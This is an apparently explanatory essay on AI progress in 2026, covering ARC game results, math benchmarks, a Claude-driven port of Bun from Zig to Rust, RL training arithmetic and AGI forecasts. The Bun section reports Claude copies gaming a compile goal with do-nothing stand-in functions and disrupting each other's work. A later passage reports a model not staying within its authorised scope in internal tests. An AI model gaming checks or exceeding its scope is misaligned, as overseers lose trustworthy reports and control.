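In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for objects and rules, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" stood for two steps of a plan. In a different set-up, where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, added rules for combat and for moving guards, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what the game displayed.

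With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize, which was best placed to predict the result, had wrongly expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines. The result still doesn't settle the question on Chollet's definition, because the action count leaves out everything a system learned beforehand. Astra was trained on far more text than any player has read, and outsiders can't check how many similar games the training included.

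OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might one day say AGI was created "about this time", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress but does not claim that it is AGI, and had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and an action always has the same effect in the same position. Much of what people do has none of these properties. Writing a novel is an extreme case, because the writer has to decide what would count as success.

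Scores in mathematics have risen similarly. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI reports a score of 98% for Astra. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) puts the best score at about 5% when the set was launched in July 2025. Epoch AI has corrected the set since then, so the two scores aren't for exactly the same problems, but no correction could account for a gap that large.

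### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

A large program is the closest parallel to a novel among these tests, because it is long, its parts depend on one another, and a detail in one file can contradict another file a hundred thousand lines away. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. People download Bun over 22 million times a month. It had 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, not counting comments. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, wanted it in another language, Rust, because Rust prevents many of the memory errors that kept occurring in the program.

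Anthropic bought Bun in 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in a good result. But anyone can test the new version, and Anthropic has used it in its own coding product since June 2026.

He ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude at work at once:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. A separate workflow recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
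2. After a trial on three files, Claude translated all 1,448. One copy wrote each file and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw the new code but none of the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong.
3. The compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors. The workflow divided these among the copies.
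4. Once the program would start, the copies ran Bun's existing tests and repaired whatever failed. Two days after the first run on the team's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.
5. When every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner checked that the tests really were running and accepted the new code.

Copies of Claude disrupted one another's work until Sumner restricted the commands they could use. When he told them to get everything to compile, they replaced difficult functions with stand-ins that compiled but did nothing, so he changed the instructions. He spent most of the 11 days reading output and adjusting the workflows, so the project needed a supervisor who knew the program well.

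Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Using the model would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. The team later found 19 faults that the translation had introduced, or one for every 28,000 lines of the original. This counts only known faults, but the rate is still very low for a text of this length.

Claude generated 690 million tokens to produce a final change that added about a million lines. If a line of code takes ten tokens, Claude generated nearly 70 tokens for every one that survived, so it did not reach this result by writing almost flawlessly. NSTAgent generated about six tokens for every one that survived.

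### Why a novel has no compiler

One of the faults that Rust prevents is "use after free", in which a program gives up a piece of memory and later tries to use it. The equivalent in a novel is a character who dies in chapter 2 and is alive in chapter 9 without explanation. Zig programmers have to watch for this fault themselves, whereas Rust's compiler rejects programs that contain it, except in code that programmers have marked as unsafe. About 4% of the new Bun is marked this way.

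Reviewers and tests can catch faults that the compiler misses. In one case, Claude's code handed a connection to another part of the system to close later, but released the memory immediately. The code compiled, but a reviewer spotted the problem. Bun's tests compare what the program does with what it should do, more than a million times on some platforms. They were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could test the new version just as well as the old one. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these tools, calls this crucial to the project.

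Even this did not catch everything. One of the 19 faults occurred because Claude had put a necessary instruction inside a debugging check. The instruction worked in the version for developers, but Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users get, so the instruction was left out too.

A scaffold can imitate some of this for fiction, as ConWriter does when it checks each scene against a list of facts. But another language model usually has to judge whether the prose fits those facts. The ConStory-Bench checker found 55% of planted contradictions. If each pass missed contradictions independently, four passes would leave about 4% of them (0.45^4). But a model that overlooks an error once will probably overlook it again, so the real figure would be higher.

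A novel may also contradict itself on purpose. A character can lie about where he was, and in a ghost story a dead woman can pour the tea. No general rule separates these contradictions from mistakes, because the difference depends on what the author is trying to do. Contradictions are still easier to test for than an unearned ending, for which it is hard to imagine any test.

The port also avoided most of what makes a novel difficult to write, because the Zig program already specified what every part of the new program should do. Claude's task was like translating a very long book. The port showed that models can keep an enormous text consistent when they have good checks, but it gave little evidence about whether they could have designed Bun.

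### What training now adds to text prediction

The checks that repaired Bun also work as a source of training. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, and a program gives each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training then changes the log-probability of each attempt in proportion to:

mark − average mark of the eight attempts

If two attempts are right, the average is 0.25. The right ones get 0.75, which makes their steps more likely in future, and the wrong ones get −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every attempt gets 0 and the model learns nothing. With a probability p of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is:

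1 − (1 − p)^8

This is 57% if p is 10%, but only 0.8% if p is 0.1%. A model therefore has to be fairly close to solving a problem before this kind of training helps much, and learning from a corpus gets it that close.

Models trained this way also learn to write longer reasoning, in which they try an approach, notice an error and start again. Nobody has to supply examples of every step, because the training makes whatever leads to a right answer more likely. With tools, a model can also run a calculation or a test and read the result. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC tests, similarly describes the best systems of 2025 as loops that propose an answer, check it against feedback and try again.

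Sceptics can fairly say they predicted that enlarging networks trained on text would not be enough, and on ARC-AGI-1 they were right. Progress came after researchers added a way of learning from success and failure, which no corpus contains. The models also used far more computation for each answer.

Proponents can point out that developers did not have to replace the network or add a logic module or separate planner. Reasoning models are mostly transformers that write one token after another, and the new training adjusts the same parameters that pretraining did. The arithmetic above suggests that this training also needed what the network had already learned from text.

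Both accounts are accurate, but the claims they defend differ greatly in importance. The narrow claim was about a training method that developers no longer use by itself. The broad claim was that there would be a limit to how well any system of this design could do on unfamiliar problems. Results like Astra's are strong evidence against the broad claim where answers can be checked.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate a field if the base model knows enough about it and the field provides an exact measure of correctness. Fiction meets the first condition but not the second, so it is probably one of the areas where these methods help least. Human reasoning also depends partly on subject matter, so the paper draws too sharp a contrast when it calls the models' dependence on knowledge strange and says that human reasoning isn't bound to particular fields in this way. In a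 logic problem by the psychologist Peter Wason, only about one person in ten picks the right cards to test a rule about letters and numbers, but most people succeed when a rule with the same logic concerns who is old enough to drink beer.

### The remaining case for a limit

LeCun has moved the emphasis of his criticism from compounding errors to world models. In September 2026 the French publication Alliancy reported his view that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has left Meta to start a company that pursues his alternative, a network that learns mainly from video and other sensory data. It would predict how a situation will change if it takes a given action:

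next state = f(present state, action)

It could then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. LeCun thinks text is a poor source for this, because people rarely write down what everyone can see, such as what happens to a full cup when someone tilts the tray.

The best reply to LeCun is that Astra did something like this in the ARC games. It worked out rules for what each action would do, used them to plan, and checked its predictions against the screen. But a grid of 4,096 cells with fixed rules is much easier to describe exactly than a kitchen, so LeCun may still be right about robots. His point is weaker for novels, because the description of a tilted cup only has to convince the reader.

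Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, a paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, argues that deep neural networks in general are poor candidates for AGI. (It also traces language models back to adversarial networks, which is not how the leading ones learn to write.) Three of its reasons concern the design itself:

- A network's inputs and outputs are fixed. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professionals at the video game StarCraft II, but at first it could play only one of the three races and only on the maps it knew. Changing the interface means training again.
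- Training needs an objective with a derivative, so that it can calculate which way to adjust the parameters. Many tasks have no such objective, and nobody may know what the best answer is.
- Networks of this kind can't take in explicit rules and symbols, which people use when they learn.

A language model's interface is fixed, but text is flexible enough for a model to describe a game, write a program or operate a tool that did not exist when its training ended. The second objection does not account for reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for the finished result, as SeqGAN's training did. The score can come from any source, including a compiler. AlphaGo Zero, which Sublime discusses at length, learned the board game Go from wins and losses alone. His question about tasks without a known best answer is a better one, and it applies directly to fiction. As for symbols, Astra wrote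 its own notation and Claude followed a written guide to translating Zig. Neither system has rules built into its structure, so Sublime could say that nothing guarantees the systems will follow them.

Gary Marcus has complained about a similar lack of reliability since GPT-3, and in September 2026 he rejected the claim that Astra is AGI. Recent results give him some support. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that this newer model ranks just above Astra on a general index of ability and leads a test of factual recall with 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. In the first version of that test, a right answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point and declining to answer scored nothing. On that scoring, 54 could mean 77 right answers and 23 wrong ones in every hundred, or 54 right answers and no wrong ones, so we can't tell from the score alone how often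 the model invents things. OpenAI has also dropped the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The reply to Marcus is that a system can be more reliable than the model inside it if it has checks that are better than the model's own judgement. Claude's first draft of Bun did not work at all, but the finished version had few known faults. Where such checks are missing, his objection stands, so a novelist who uses a model has to read the whole book.

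People also cite a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. This shows that doubt about scaling was mainstream, but it is weaker evidence that the doubt was correct, because the question left open what counted as a current approach. A respondent who expected AGI to come from large language models with better training could still have answered "unlikely". The survey also predates nearly all the results in this section.

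### Forecasts in 2026

Expert opinion on when AGI will arrive still varies widely. Brockman thinks it may already have arrived. In July 2026, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026 and got much later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

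Part of this gap comes from the definitions. The institute asked about a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which would presumably include novelists. The experts may also be too cautious. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and its survey closed several months before Astra's scores came out.
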